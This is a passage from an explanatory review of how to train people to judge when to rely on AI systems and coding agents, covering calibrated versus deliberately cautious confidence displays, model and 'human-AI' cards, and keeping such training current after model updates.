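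The likely reason is that participants copied the AI's general level of certainty. Novices classified about 70% of the cells correctly but often gave answers close to 0% or 100%. For someone who is right 70% of the time, stating 95% confidence in every answer gives an expected Brier score of 0.27, while stating 75% gives 0.21. An AI that is right 94% of the time should be nearly certain, so novices who match the confidence shown in a well-calibrated display will be overconfident.

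The participants didn't learn which cells to be less certain about. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in every group, and the group that saw the cautious probabilities did not clearly improve more than the others at separating blasts from other cells. After correcting for each person's overall tendency to be too certain, the researchers found very little remaining improvement, and about the same amount in each group. So the cautious display made people less certain in general, which would help overconfident people and harm anyone already too cautious.

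To use this method, a designer has to accept that the most accurate description of an AI may not be the best one for teaching people. Suppose a tool showed an 80% chance of success for patches that were correct 94% of the time. The tool might teach an overconfident developer to doubt her own judgements, but it would also lead her to underestimate the agent and check too many good patches. The paper says its result doesn't justify secretly misreporting an AI's confidence, and it recommends keeping the true probability available and disclosing any adjustment. The experiment didn't test whether the cautious display would still work if people knew it was deliberately cautious.

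The participants were also judging cells rather than predicting the AI's mistakes. The closest equivalent for a developer is deciding for herself whether a finished patch is correct. A cautious display might improve the calibration of that judgement, but nothing in the experiment suggests it would help her choose which tasks to delegate. The test took place in the same session as the training, so the benefit may not last.

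### What a model card can tell a user

Developers of AI systems often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, training data and performance. Users could also read about the model's weaknesses there, but a 2024 analysis of published model cards found a limitations section in only 17.4% of them.

Mozannar and colleagues gave their participants a similar document, which they called a human-AI card. It listed the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on particular kinds of cases. They describe this as the minimum that people should know before working with an AI. But every group received the card, including people who had no lessons, so the trials can't show whether reading it helped.

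The card for the traffic-light task shows how documentation can be accurate but hard to use. It listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four, but people looking at a blurred photograph don't yet know how many traffic lights it contains. They could recognise images without cars and images taken in daytime or overcast weather, but the AI's accuracy on these, 83% and 75% respectively, was close to its average of 78%. Documentation for a coding agent could have the same problem if it said that the agent struggles with changes to many files, because developers often don't know how many files a change will affect until somebody has made it.

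A card's averages can also be wrong for the people who read it. This card gave human accuracy as 72%, but participants working alone scored 78.5%, about the same as the AI. Someone who believed the card would have thought the AI was clearly more accurate than she was.

Among these experiments, the closest to a test of documentation is in Behzad and colleagues' study, where one group learned only the AI's overall accuracy. Telling people that the AI was right 80% of the time raised their odds of following its predictions by about a third, and the increase was almost the same for right and wrong predictions. The increase for wrong predictions could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the statement helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

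*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the related criticism that benchmark scores may mean little to ordinary users. It suggests plain summaries of how to expect a model to behave, to correct people's mistaken generalisations from one task to another. To test such a summary for a coding agent, researchers could give some developers the agent's model card, others a page on the kinds of task it fails at, and the rest a page about its features. All the developers would then predict the outcomes of the same runs. The page on failures would have to describe tasks in terms that developers can recognise from the request, and draw on a different set of runs so that it didn't give away the answers.

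### How long each kind of training stays useful

Coding agents change often, and updates affect each kind of training differently. An update can't make a general warning wrong about a particular weakness, because the warning doesn't mention any, but it can cause the warning to make users' predictions worse. Suppose a developer gives every task an 80% chance of success, and her agent succeeds at 60%. A warning that lowers all her predictions by 20 percentage points improves her Brier score by 0.04. If an update then raises the agent's success rate to 80%, the same reduction makes her score 0.04 worse than if she had ignored the warning.

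Descriptions of weak spots can go out of date when the model changes. In the school mathematics problems that Stringham and colleagues used, five kinds of problem were worth teaching users about for GPT-3.5, but only one was for GPT-4o. A user who had learned to avoid all five would have been wrong to keep avoiding at least four of them after switching to GPT-4o. Lessons about which tasks are harder than others may last longer, since different coding agents tend to struggle with the same tasks.

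Keeping the descriptions current also takes work. The onboarding method can find and describe new patterns automatically, but it first needs records of people doing the task with the new version. Mozannar and colleagues collected such records from 25 people for the traffic-light trial. Asking a language model to summarise an agent's latest failures would be quicker, but someone would have to check the summary for accuracy.

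Practice with feedback lets people adjust to an update without anyone rewriting a lesson, as players in the Marvin game did when the AI's errors changed. But they need to find out promptly whether the AI was right, and developers may not. Feedback also may not correct overconfidence. The paper on white blood cells cites earlier research in which learning the outcome after each judgement did not improve people's calibration.

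A team could provide quicker feedback by keeping a set of tasks with reliable tests and running them after each update. Suppose the old version of an agent failed at 40% of renames, and the team tries the new version on 20 different ones. If the failure rate hasn't changed, there is only about a 5% chance of seeing four or fewer failures. If it has fallen to 10%, the chance is about 96%. Four or fewer failures would give the team good reason to drop its warning about renames. Developers could also write down their predictions before seeing the results, which would give them practice and show whether they had adjusted their expectations to the new version.
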